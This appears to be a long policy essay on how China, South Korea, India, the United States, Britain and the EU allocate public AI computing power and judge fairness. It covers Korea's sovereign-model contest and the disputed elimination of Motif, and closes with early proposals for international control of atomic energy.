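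Open-weight models are a more substantial contribution. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and sell it. An Indonesian hospital can run it on its own servers and keep patient records in the country. The Chinese government cannot switch that copy off, whereas British users lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours of an American order.

The hospital still needs hardware. R1 has 671 billion parameters and normally stores each in one byte, so it takes up about 671 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least five of them just to hold its parameters. Smaller versions can run on cheaper machines but are less capable. Open weights therefore help most in places that already have some compute, and a country without it may end up renting time from an American or Chinese cloud company.

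### Influence and benefit

Chinese officials and companies have much to gain from giving models away. Engineers who build on Alibaba's models may later become customers of its cloud service. Free models also make it harder for American developers to charge high prices. A government that depends on Chinese training and technology may be more willing to support Beijing when countries negotiate standards. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models have often avoided political questions or given official answers to them. Foreign users with enough skilled staff can retrain an open model to answer differently, but others may use it unchanged.

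However, companies had their own reasons for releasing their models openly. Liang said in a 2024 interview that publishing research was more a matter of culture than of business and helped to attract talented people. Open release also suits a company that is short of chips, because foreign users run the model on their own machines. The government could benefit from this without having planned it. In *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua describes the new intergovernmental organisation as a step towards making AI an "international public good".

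Recipients of free Chinese models benefit from the copies they already have, whatever China's motive. An Ethiopian start-up that adapts one to Amharic keeps its work even if China only wanted a vote in return. If Chinese subsidies helped pay for the model, Chinese taxpayers have partly funded that start-up. Krugman warned that support for a national industry can end up benefiting foreign customers in this way.

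The government's motive matters more for models that developers have not yet released. If China allows open release to gain influence, it will have less reason to do so once foreigners depend on its companies, or once a Chinese model is so far ahead that Beijing wants to keep it at home. In 2020 it restricted exports of the kind of algorithm that selects videos on TikTok, which gave it a say in any sale of the app. Open weights therefore let foreign users keep existing models but don't guarantee them access to future ones. Users can reduce the risk by keeping local copies and avoiding software that works with only one developer's models.

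### What outsiders can check

The answers to the five questions vary widely among Chinese policies. Shenzhen publishes how much of a contract its vouchers cover and gives start-ups a higher rate than large companies, so applicants can estimate what they should receive. Open weights don't need to be allocated, because one person's download doesn't reduce what is available to others.

The government is much more secretive where chips are scarce. The industry and commerce ministries approved H200 purchases while the planning agency worked on the conditions, and customs officers controlled what entered the country. Reuters's sources on the ban in state-funded data centres did not identify the regulators that had issued the order or know whether it applied nationwide. Officials had not published the order, according to Tom's Hardware.

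Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials treated similar buyers alike. Officials may have put ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek ahead of other buyers because those companies would use the chips best, or because they had the closest contacts with ministries. Choosing on merit would produce nearly the same list as favoring famous companies. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the applications from companies still waiting, including how many chips each requested and what it planned to do with them.

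Under Chinese law, officials who refuse a company an administrative licence must explain the refusal in writing and tell the company how to seek a review. But officials gave much of the guidance on Nvidia's chips in notices and private meetings. A company told to buy H200s only when necessary has no refusal to challenge, and it may depend on the same officials for its next approval.

Ownership is easier to trace than chip allocations. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found that company registration records listed China Mobile and China Telecom among DeepSeek's investors by 20 November 2026, although DeepSeek had not yet announced the details of its second funding round.

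## South Korea's and India's publicly funded processors for chosen developers

South Korea's government held a contest to choose which AI developers to support. It lent teams processors, tested their models about every six months and eliminated the weakest. India subsidises computing time for a much wider range of users, but it also gives large blocks of processors to selected model builders.

### Five teams and their chips

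The Korean science ministry launched its contest in June 2025 to make the country less dependent on foreign models. It wanted Korean models to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. Fifteen consortia applied, according to The Asia Business Daily's *15 Teams Including Naver, LG, and Kakao Join the Independent AI Model*. On 4 August the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to keep four after the first round, three after the second and two in 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*.

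The government lent processors to Upstage, NC AI and LG. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) reports that SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, which were also contestants, had won a separate tender to supply processors for the project. Support included broadcast video worth 20 billion won (about $15 million) as training data, and the government planned to promote the chosen teams as "K-AI" companies.

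South Korea's government provided about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 for the second half. A ministry official put the cost of six months' rental at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). That is about $7 an hour per chip if each team gets 1,000 chips, or about $20 if three teams share them. Since $20 would be very expensive, the promise was probably 1,000 per team. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so each team would have the equivalent of about 2,300 H100s. OpenAI was using more than 700 times as many at the end of 2025.

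### What counts as "from scratch"

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. LG came first, and NC AI scored too low to continue. Naver Cloud was eliminated because the ministry decided that its model failed the originality standard, as Digital Today's *government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* explains. The project was meant to produce Korean models trained from scratch, with developers setting all of the weights through their own training. Naver had fine-tuned existing weights from Qwen, a family of models made by China's Alibaba, for its model's encoder, the part that turns images into numbers the rest of the model can process.

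Naver had a reasonable case for using Alibaba's encoder. Developers often borrow encoders so they can spend more on the harder parts of a model. Alibaba can't take back weights that Naver has already copied, so a borrowed encoder creates much less dependence than a rented foreign model. But the ministry was also paying teams to learn how to build models, and a team that borrows a component learns less about making it. Naver might also have needed Alibaba's next encoder to keep up.

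The standard covered only part of what makes a model Korean. All the teams could use American chips, and one later used training data from an American company without being disqualified. The aim of training "from scratch" did not specify which components a team could borrow. The evaluation did not take Naver's explanation into account, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), although teams had ten days to object before the results became final. Digital Today reports that Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon rejected complaints that the ministry had stood by while the teams argued about originality, saying experts had still been evaluating the models.

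The ministry eliminated two teams instead of the one it had planned, so it opened an extra place. Earlier applicants, new companies and the two eliminated teams could apply. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao said within days that they were not interested, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). The start-up Motif Technologies, which the ministry had passed over in 2025, took the place.

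### How the highest-ranked model lost

In the second round, the ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgment and 25 for user tests. The largest benchmark was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. The ministry eliminated Motif's model on 18 August, although it scored 47 on the index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. According to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, the ministry said that Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and was the best from outside the United States and China.

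The table shows the scores that the ministry later released, as reported in ZDNet Korea's *베일 벗은 독파모 AI 평가 점수* (2026).

| Test (maximum points) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Korean benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Professional users (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
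| Public panel (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

The ministry had awarded roughly a quarter of a point for each point on the global index, and Motif objected that this formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG to about four points. If the ministry had instead given the best of the four models all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, the total scores would have been 80.4 for SK Telecom, 80.2 for Upstage, 78.9 for Motif and 77.7 for LG, and LG would have been eliminated.

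The user tests were just as important, since without their 25 points Motif would have come second and LG last. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that the public panel had not changed the result. He was right about the panel alone, but the two user tests together did change it. Motif asked whether the testers had known which company made each model. If they had, LG and SK Telecom may have gained from being household names.

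None of this shows that the ministry rigged the contest for LG. It had agreed the criteria with the teams and published them before it knew the scores. Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, accepted the low score on the Korean benchmark and said the company had put less effort into Korean because it wanted to compete globally. The ministry wanted models that Korean companies would use. It praised SK Telecom's large commercial deployments and Upstage's work with the internet portal Daum. Rewarding such work is sensible, but it favours companies that already have many customers.

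### Complaints and replies

Motif filed its objection on 27 August. It asked for detailed scores and the reasons for them, but did not try to get back into the contest. The ministry had published only averages and the gaps between teams because it feared low scores would hurt companies. It released every team's scores that evening after the other teams agreed.

Motif then questioned how the ministry had chosen and instructed the experts. Competitors accused Motif of constantly changing its complaint. One told ZDNet Korea that naming the experts would make it impossible to use them again, which matters in a country with few independent ones. But another contestant agreed with Motif that the teams could not tell how the ministry had selected the experts or what standards the experts had applied.

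Competitors also suspected Motif of tuning its model to do well on the tests. The American company AfterQuery, which sells data and training methods for improving weak areas of a model, had called itself Motif's "sole data partner". According to iNews24, Motif replied that it had bought the data to make its model better at carrying out tasks, and that this had raised its scores. At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis checked the model and found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting to the tests.

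On 10 September the National IT Industry Promotion Agency dismissed the objection. ZDNet Korea reported that the decision gave no reasons, though the ministry promised to explain it to Motif separately. The right to object had forced the government to disclose far more than it intended, but the agency that ruled on the objection also helps to run the contest.

### A bigger contest before the first one ended

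By then the ministry doubted its own plan. Ryu said officials began reconsidering it in April, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, and that the companies and experts they consulted agreed the competition had changed. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, pointed out that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began. "What was lacking was our strategy," Han wrote (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

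In October the ministry confirmed that the three remaining teams would continue and that it would choose two finalists in February 2027. It also announced a separate project to build a frontier model, in which the government would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). That is about 39 times the cost of the processors for the contest's third round. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and the rest for training data. Companies would have to match the government's investment.

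The contestants had spent more than a year competing for a prize that now looked small. Ryu said the two finalists could reasonably expect some advantage in the new project, but companies outside the contest also deserved a fair chance. Officials had not decided how to balance these claims or how to score the third round, although ZDNet Korea reports that the round had started in September. Teams cannot plan their work around criteria they have not seen, and officials who write the criteria late already know each team's strengths. The ministry was discussing the criteria with the teams and planned to have each company confirm in writing that it understood them.

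The new project would also make the government an investor, with the same conflict of interest that Washington has over Intel.

### India's shared pool

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about ₹104 billion over five years. Private cloud companies supply most of the processors at prices set by tender, and the government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. Start-ups, small companies, universities, researchers, students and public bodies can apply. By late 2025 the government reported about 38,000 processors in the pool and an average subsidised price of about ₹65 an hour, less than one US dollar.

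The government also chose companies to build Indian foundation models. It chose Sarvam AI first, in April 2025, and was to give it 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 11% of the 38,000 processors, but the pool was only about half that size at the time. Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI followed in May. The government later chose others, including BharatGen, a university-led group, so not all the large allocations went to companies.

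A university team that rents eight processors for 30 days uses 5,760 processor-hours and pays about ₹374,000 at the average price. Sarvam's allocation is about 17.9 million processor-hours, enough for about 3,100 such teams. A large language model needs thousands of processors working together, so dividing them among 3,100 teams would not produce one. But counting approved applicants would make the scheme look far more evenly shared than counting processor-hours. Data on the hours delivered to each kind of user, and how long each had to wait, would show whether the large projects crowded out the small ones.

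### Contest or subsidy

India's general subsidy requires officials to judge much less. A hospital that thinks a model is worth building can pay its share and try, without first persuading a panel that the project is nationally important. However, a 40% discount helps only applicants who can afford the other 60%. The Korean government paid for its teams' processors, so a start-up with good engineers but little money could train a much larger model than it could otherwise afford.

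A contest also lets the government learn about each team before it spends more. Krugman doubted that officials could know enough to pick winners, and repeated tests partly answer that doubt. The ministry passed over Motif in 2025 and learned a year later that Motif had built the country's highest-ranked model, but then eliminated the company. A contest improves a government's choices only if its tests measure what the government wants, and the ministry wanted both a model close to the world's best and one immediately useful to Koreans. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University, quoted by 서 (2026) in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게*, urged the ministry to set specific targets for usefulness before the third round, so that companies could prepare properly and accept the result.

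Customers may conclude that an eliminated company has poor technology. That risk may help explain why Naver Cloud and NC AI refused a second chance. The government still selected a group led by Naver Cloud in September to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

### Fairness at home and abroad

As a way of choosing among Korean applicants, the second round does fairly well on the five questions. The science ministry made the decision, and the four teams knew the scoring weights in advance and took the same tests. The loser could object, although the appeal was weak. The public can now recalculate the result, which few American or Chinese decisions about chips allow, but the expert scores remain hard to check. The first round was worse, because the ministry eliminated Naver under a disputed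 standard and then changed the number of places.

Both governments wanted national developers, so a better model from Japan or France could not win. Their security argument for favoring these developers became stronger in June 2026, when an American order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. But the order doesn't show that every foreign-owned company working in Korea or India would be an unsafe user of public processors.

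Published rules therefore made Korean patronage fairer to Korean companies, and they could have done so without making it any fairer to foreigners.

It is harder to judge whether the models justify providing the processors. Korea's support for the third round costs about $90 million, which is cheap for three large models if people use them. The ministry said the gap with the world's best models had narrowed since the first round. But Motif joined only after that round and had at most a few months of public support before the second, so its success is weak evidence of what the processors achieved. In February 2026, Sarvam unveiled models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, focused on Indian languages. They may be valuable to people whom American developers serve badly, even if they are much less capable than the best models.

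Korean and Indian users can also download Chinese open-weight models for free. The public money is well spent only if the domestic models are better at local work, or if the engineers who built them could keep the country supplied with models when foreign developers stop sharing theirs. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects Korean companies and public bodies to prefer a frontier-level Korean model once one exists, and questions the need to continue the original contest (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Bae answers that many industries need a cheaper, faster or more specialised model. A good test of Bae's claim would be how many companies still pay to use the finalists' models after the free access to processors ends.

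## Public computing for research and start-ups in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Most users of public supercomputers in America and Europe are scientists and small companies that cannot afford to rent enough chips. Their aims are more modest than those of the teams in South Korea's contest, which wanted to build a national AI model. Experts often rank their applications, which should make favouritism harder. But governments still decide who may apply, how much computing time to set aside for their own priorities and who runs the machines.

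### Donated computing and laboratory partnerships in the United States

In January 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), because academics were falling behind companies that could buy their own chips. It estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, began with a far cheaper pilot in January 2024. Ten other federal agencies joined, along with 25 companies and non-profits that contributed computing time, software, data or training. Nvidia pledged technology worth $30 million, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

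Researchers at American universities, non-profits and public agencies can apply to the pilot, as can small companies with federal grants. Applicants describe their project in a few pages and estimate how much computing it needs. Reviewers judge the proposals, and staff match each successful project with a suitable machine. The foundation assigned all the first 35 projects, announced in May 2024, to publicly funded systems. By September 2025 the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams.

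Donations stretch a small budget, but each donor decides what to give and for how long. Donating is also good marketing, because a student who learns on free Nvidia chips will probably want them in a later job.

In September 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run the resource permanently, little more than 1% of the task force's estimate. The money is mainly for coordination, so researchers would still depend on computing that agencies and companies choose to supply.

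The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, uses much larger machines. The order directs the Department of Energy to link the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories and use AI to speed up research in fields such as nuclear fusion. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, that had answered a request for information or were already working with the laboratories.

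Companies also help pay for the laboratories' machines. The department announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD in October 2025 for two supercomputers at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. It hosts them, the companies supply the equipment and capital, and both sides share the computing power. At Argonne, near Chicago, Nvidia and Oracle plan a system with 100,000 chips, about 18 times as many as Britain's largest public machine has.

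Laboratories get new chips sooner this way than if they waited for Congress to pay for everything. However, the department and the company negotiate how much of a machine each can use before any scientist applies for time on it, so reviewers can allocate only the share left for research.

### How Britain allocates supercomputer time

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two supercomputers. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn, at Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel chips. In its October 2026 call for small projects, the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), replaced Dawn with Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine.

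UKRI awards computing time in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work. If every GPU in Isambard-AI ran nonstop for a year, the machine would supply about 48 million GPU hours. The table includes the routes listed in Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and the earlier Innovator route.

| Route | Who can apply | Maximum GPU hours | Equivalent in chips running continuously |
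|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 10,000 over 3 months | 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies registered in the UK | 20,000 over 3 months | 9 |
| Innovator | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 150,000 over 6 months | 34 |
| AI Open Access | Projects in the government's priority fields for AI in science | 1,400,000 over 6 or 12 months | 160–320 |

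The largest awards are for fields the government has chosen, including nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technologies. A historian with an excellent proposal could use the Gateway route but would not qualify for AI Open Access.

Even the criteria for the Gateway route include support for the government's industrial strategy, missions or other policy priorities, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Officials give each application a light review and sort it into one of three tiers. They allocate computing time to the top tier first, then the middle one, and draw lots when there is not enough for everyone. First-time users have priority in the top tier.

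Companies also have to spend some of their own money on the project. When a company is developing a product, the computing it receives can make up at most 45% of the project's eligible costs if the company is small, and 25% if it is large. To receive computing worth £20,000, a small company would have to spend about £24,400 of its own, and a large one £60,000. Universities are exempt. These limits come from British subsidy law, and they make it harder for a large company to use a public machine as a cheap substitute for its own.

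### One application from start to finish

Suppose a university team wants 100,000 GPU hours to train a model that reads heart scans. It applies under the Innovator call, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, which had about 2 million GPU hours to distribute when UKRI updated it in December 2025. The process works as follows:

1. The team normally has to have used a smaller award already. If it has not, UKRI treats the first month as a trial and holds back the full allocation until the team has shown that its plan is feasible, for example by using 10,000 hours.
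2. The team submits two documents. Reviewers score only the one that covers the project's potential, its ethics, its contribution to British AI research and whether it really needs so much computing.
3. UKRI checks that the team is eligible and the project is within the programme's scope.
4. The team reviews about five other applications to the same call, while other applicants review its own. If it misses the deadline for its reviews, UKRI rejects its proposal.
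5. UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers and allocates time to the top tier first, by lottery if necessary. It then draws lots in the middle tier until the time runs out.
6. Officials at UKRI or the science ministry make the final decision and send an offer.

Applicants who review each other's proposals have a reason to mark down their competitors. UKRI therefore divides applicants into pools, each with its own budget. Each team reviews proposals from outside its pool, so its scores cannot change its own ranking. It still reads other applicants' plans, which may worry a start-up more than a university.

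Suppose the team's pool has 500,000 hours and every proposal asks for 100,000. Three top-tier proposals would take 300,000 hours, leaving enough for two more. If six proposals are in the middle tier, including the team's heart-scan project, a lottery gives each a one in three chance. A lottery is reasonable here because reviewers often cannot tell which of six good proposals is best. It also stops officials from settling close cases in favour of the most famous university.

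If the team wins, it gets the equivalent of about 23 chips running continuously for six months. UKRI and the ministry can pause its work to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", though they promise as much notice as possible. The call does not define either phrase, though a pause would be reasonable in a pandemic. Reviewers give applicants feedback, but the call does not mention an appeal. A rejected team could ask a court to review the decision, but that is slow and expensive when only six months of computing is at stake.

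The whole Innovator budget was about 4% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year, so even very fair rules for this call may have little effect on who uses most of the machine.

### What the British evaluation found

The consultancy London Economics evaluated AIRR's construction and first period of use to find out whether the programme had improved access to computing and led to more research, better skills, wider use of AI and safer AI. Its contract, worth about £265,000, ran from February 2025 to March 2026, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website.

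Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that London Economics called the project's speed and efficiency "remarkable". Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. In a survey of users, the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report on Britain's wider investment in AI computing put the return at £6 for every £1 of public money.

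The survey is better evidence that the scheme is useful than that it is fair, because people who received free computing time are likely to approve of the scheme. Rejected applicants might have described it differently. The number of universities is encouraging, but, as with India's pool, a count of projects shows little about who got most of the hours.

Another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated future demand for computing power on the government's behalf. According to Salmon's report of its figures, current demand is equivalent to 33–40 billion hours a year on Nvidia H100 chips, and national facilities meet around 15% of Britain's demand. If both figures describe Britain, national facilities would be supplying at least 5 billion hours a year. That is about 100 times what Isambard-AI can produce, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or measure something else. Ministers should not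 use them to decide how many chips to buy until someone has explained the difference.

### Start-ups on the scientists' machines

AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period London Economics studied, but the consultants saw signs that demand was nearing that limit, particularly because of Sovereign AI. This government-backed venture fund, which has up to £500 million, buys shares in British AI companies and gives start-ups access to the national supercomputers.

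Science and industrial policy therefore draw on the same machines. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes access for "a small number of strategically significant AI companies". The fund assesses applicants on their importance to British capability, growth prospects, technical quality and need for computing. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* values the access at around £20 million a year. At an assumed price of £2 per GPU hour, that would buy 10 million hours a year, or five times the budget of the Innovator call.

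There are good reasons to let start-ups use a public supercomputer. A company may need hundreds of connected chips for a few weeks, which are expensive to rent, and the public benefits if its product works. According to the UK government, an independent panel of AI researchers judged the applications in the fund's early pilot call for researchers. But applicants needed previous experience of using GPUs for frontier research, which favoured people who had already had access to them.

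More seriously, the fund's shareholdings give it the same conflict of interest that the US Commerce Department has over Intel, although the sums are far smaller. If a company that Sovereign AI partly owns and an unrelated rival both want the last 200,000 hours of computing time, the fund has a financial reason to prefer its own investment. An allocation panel independent of the fund would remove most of this conflict.

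Sovereign AI also helps its companies find a customer. In August 2026 the government launched a competition for contracts worth up to £100 million (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). The first four challenges were to raise productivity in the health service, connect AI systems in defence, make computing more efficient and manage the risks of AI agents. The competition is open to UK-registered start-ups and small and medium-sized companies, which can receive some payments in advance and keep the rights to what they invent.

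The budget had grown to £180 million by 2 December, when ministers announced the first two winners. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), Arondite won £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword won £2 million to run open-weight models for the government on British infrastructure, aiming to halve the cost per unit of output.

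Doubleword had earlier tripled this kind of efficiency on Isambard-AI. Access to the public machine may therefore have helped it win a public contract, which is how Sovereign AI is supposed to work. This can also widen an early advantage, since a rival without access to Isambard-AI would have had less to show the judges. But scientists may benefit too if Doubleword succeeds, because the computing challenge is partly meant to get more work out of AIRR.

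The Treasury said the scheme would put innovative start-ups on "a level playing field, no matter their size". That fairly describes how it treats small British companies compared with larger ones, but the scheme openly favours companies registered in Britain over those that are not.

### Free time at Europe's AI Factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership between the EU and participating countries, buys supercomputers and shares them across borders. It is setting up 19 AI Factories, which are centres that combine a supercomputer with advice and training. There are three ways for companies to get time:

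- **Playground** is for beginners who need little computing. EuroHPC JU considers applications in the order they arrive, checks eligibility and technical feasibility, and decides within two working days.
- **Fast Lane** offers experienced users up to 50,000 GPU hours for at most three months, with approval in four working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*.
- **Large Scale** is for projects that need more than 50,000 hours. EuroHPC evaluates them in batches twice a month.

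Small and medium-sized AI companies, including start-ups, pay nothing for computing time they use for innovation. Other companies can pay for what they use, according to LUMI, the supercomputer centre in Finland.

The queue for smaller awards leaves officials little room for favouritism, and a start-up does not have to persuade anyone that it is strategically important. Applicants who hear about the scheme early have an advantage, but it is much smaller than in an annual competition because decisions take two days.

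For large awards of computing time, winners of certain grants from the European Innovation Council, which funds promising start-ups, have priority and need no further evaluation, according to the ADR Association (2025), an industry body for AI, data and robotics. This saves the experts from judging the same company twice, but a company that the first panel wrongly rejects loses both the grant and priority for computing time.

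The association also reports that this industrial track can use at most 30% of EuroHPC's time. Host countries control the rest of the time on each machine, so if EuroHPC held half the time on a machine, companies on this track could use at most 15% of the total. Britain could set a similar limit for Sovereign AI so that scientists know how much time they could lose to industry.

Foreign ownership does not automatically exclude a company from using EuroHPC computers. According to EuroHPC JU, applicants must be established or located in an EU country, another country that participates in EuroHPC, or one associated with the EU's earlier research programme, Horizon 2020. A start-up in Berlin with an American investor can meet this rule. A small Berlin subsidiary of Microsoft could too, but it would probably have to pay, because the EU's standard definition of a small company counts the staff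 and turnover of a controlling parent. The United States, by contrast, bases exemptions from its new country licences for chips on where the buyer's headquarters or parent company is.

### Seven gigafactories and few firm commitments

The EU also wants much larger sites, called AI gigafactories, which must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI Factories. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), published on 30 July, EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories from groups of companies, investors and public bodies. The total investment would be about €30 billion, of which EuroHPC expected more than €20 billion to come from private investors.

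*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion was committed at the launch. Most of the public money is due to come from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028. Bids were due by 12 November, but none had arrived by late October, and officials moved the deadline to 3 December, according to *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026). The lack of early bids is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, since bidders often wait until the last days.

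Governments were late too. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave bidders in one of its two lots until 4 February 2027, so that countries could finish their budget procedures and promise their share. The December deadline still applied to the other lot.

EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects each site to start operating within 18 months of being chosen. At the recent rate of growth, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter would quadruple in that time, so a site that seems very large when it is proposed may be ordinary by the time it opens.

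### Who would control a gigafactory's capacity

The EU can contribute up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, or buy access time of the same value, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2025). The host country must at least match the EU's payment, under guidance that EuroHPC JU issued before the tender. In return, the EU and the host get part of the site's capacity for five years.

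If the equipment costs €4 billion and both public funders pay the full 17%, each contributes €680 million, for a total of €1.36 billion, or 34%. If capacity is divided in the same proportion, the private partners control the other 66% and can sell it to whoever pays. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender's description of a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". With capacity split this way, a hospital or university would have public access to at most about a third of the machine and would have to buy any further capacity as an ordinary, probably small, customer.

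Ownership matters more here than at the AI Factories because the successful bidder operates the site. The EuroHPC guidance limits participation by companies from outside the participating countries where their involvement would threaten the EU's security, interests or autonomy, but in principle exempts companies from countries with a suitable cooperation agreement. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) adds that the law includes a majority-ownership rule for bidding groups and excludes "high-risk vendors" from the supply chain.

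The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, urged officials to protect European control and supported gigafactories as a way to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology providers. These companies have reason to worry about being cut off, as British users of Anthropic's models were in June. Some might also gain business if officials kept American cloud companies out.

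A European operator could decide which Europeans use the machine, but the US government could still stop it from getting replacement chips. The tender is meant to strengthen European suppliers of both software and hardware, but it also requires huge numbers of the most advanced processors, and Stan notes that these will still be American.

The selection rules are meant to keep national governments from choosing their own champions. Independent experts and a financial institution evaluate the bids, and countries have no role in evaluation or selection. Under the guidance, national officials should not discuss the content of a future bid with particular groups. The rules also help to show, for legal purposes, that the payments are not aid from a national government to a company it picked.

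But EuroHPC's governing board, which includes representatives of the participating countries, formally selects the winners. A government must also promise money before a site on its territory can win, so it can block every bid there by refusing to commit funds.

### How far peer review protects fairness

Peer review is most useful as a safeguard against a minister or official who wants a particular applicant to win. In the British Innovator call, that person would have to influence several reviewers and perhaps a lottery, or overrule the result. Officials make the final decision and could overrule the result, but people who had read the proposals might notice.

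Peer review offers much less protection against decisions that officials make before reviewers see any applications. Suppose a public machine has 40 million usable hours a year. Ministers reserve 35 million for priority sciences and chosen start-ups, and leave 5 million for an open competition in which 100 teams each ask for 100,000 hours. Fifty teams win. If ministers then reserve another 2 million hours, only 30 win. Twenty good projects lose their place even if the reviewers do their work perfectly.

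Governments can be right to reserve computing time for particular purposes. Medical research may deserve more computing than a slightly better chatbot, and elected ministers have a better claim to make that choice than a panel of computer scientists. They should make it publicly and before they know who has applied. Many applicants could win under a priority for "medical research", but not under one written around a single company's product, even if experts then agree that the company's proposal is excellent.

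The smaller British and European awards do well on the five questions. Officials publish the criteria and apply the same procedure to every eligible applicant, and few officials have anything to gain from the result. The British awards do worst on appeals. An unsuccessful bidder for a European gigafactory can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, which is realistic for a group planning to spend billions but not for a start-up that wants 50,000 hours of computing time.

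Sovereign AI does worse because it can profit from its own decisions and because "strategic relevance" can mean many things. The Genesis partnerships are also hard to check, since an outsider would need to know what other companies offered and what each partner received in return.

It would be most useful for all of these programmes to publish how many hours each route delivers, who the largest recipients are, and how many hours rejected applicants requested. Scientists would have little to complain about if British start-ups chosen by Sovereign AI took 5% of Isambard-AI's computing time. But if the start-ups' share were 40% while good research proposals lost in a lottery, the machine would have become mainly a tool of industrial policy, even if the reviewing improved.

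## Shared international control of computing power

EuroHPC shows that governments can share supercomputers when none of them is far ahead, but sharing is harder when one country has most of the chips. The United States faced a similar choice about whether to share control of atomic energy in 1946, communications satellites in 1964 and internet domain names in 2016.

### The Baruch Plan for atomic energy

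In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every reactor able to make material for bombs. Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan* that they preferred ownership to inspection because power stations and weapons depend on much the same processes. An inspector would have to judge what a government meant to do with its reactor. If only the authority could run such reactors, any government that built one would clearly be breaking the rules.

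Under the advisers' scheme, set out in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the authority would spread its plants across several countries. According to the report, a government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions, and other countries could still respond.

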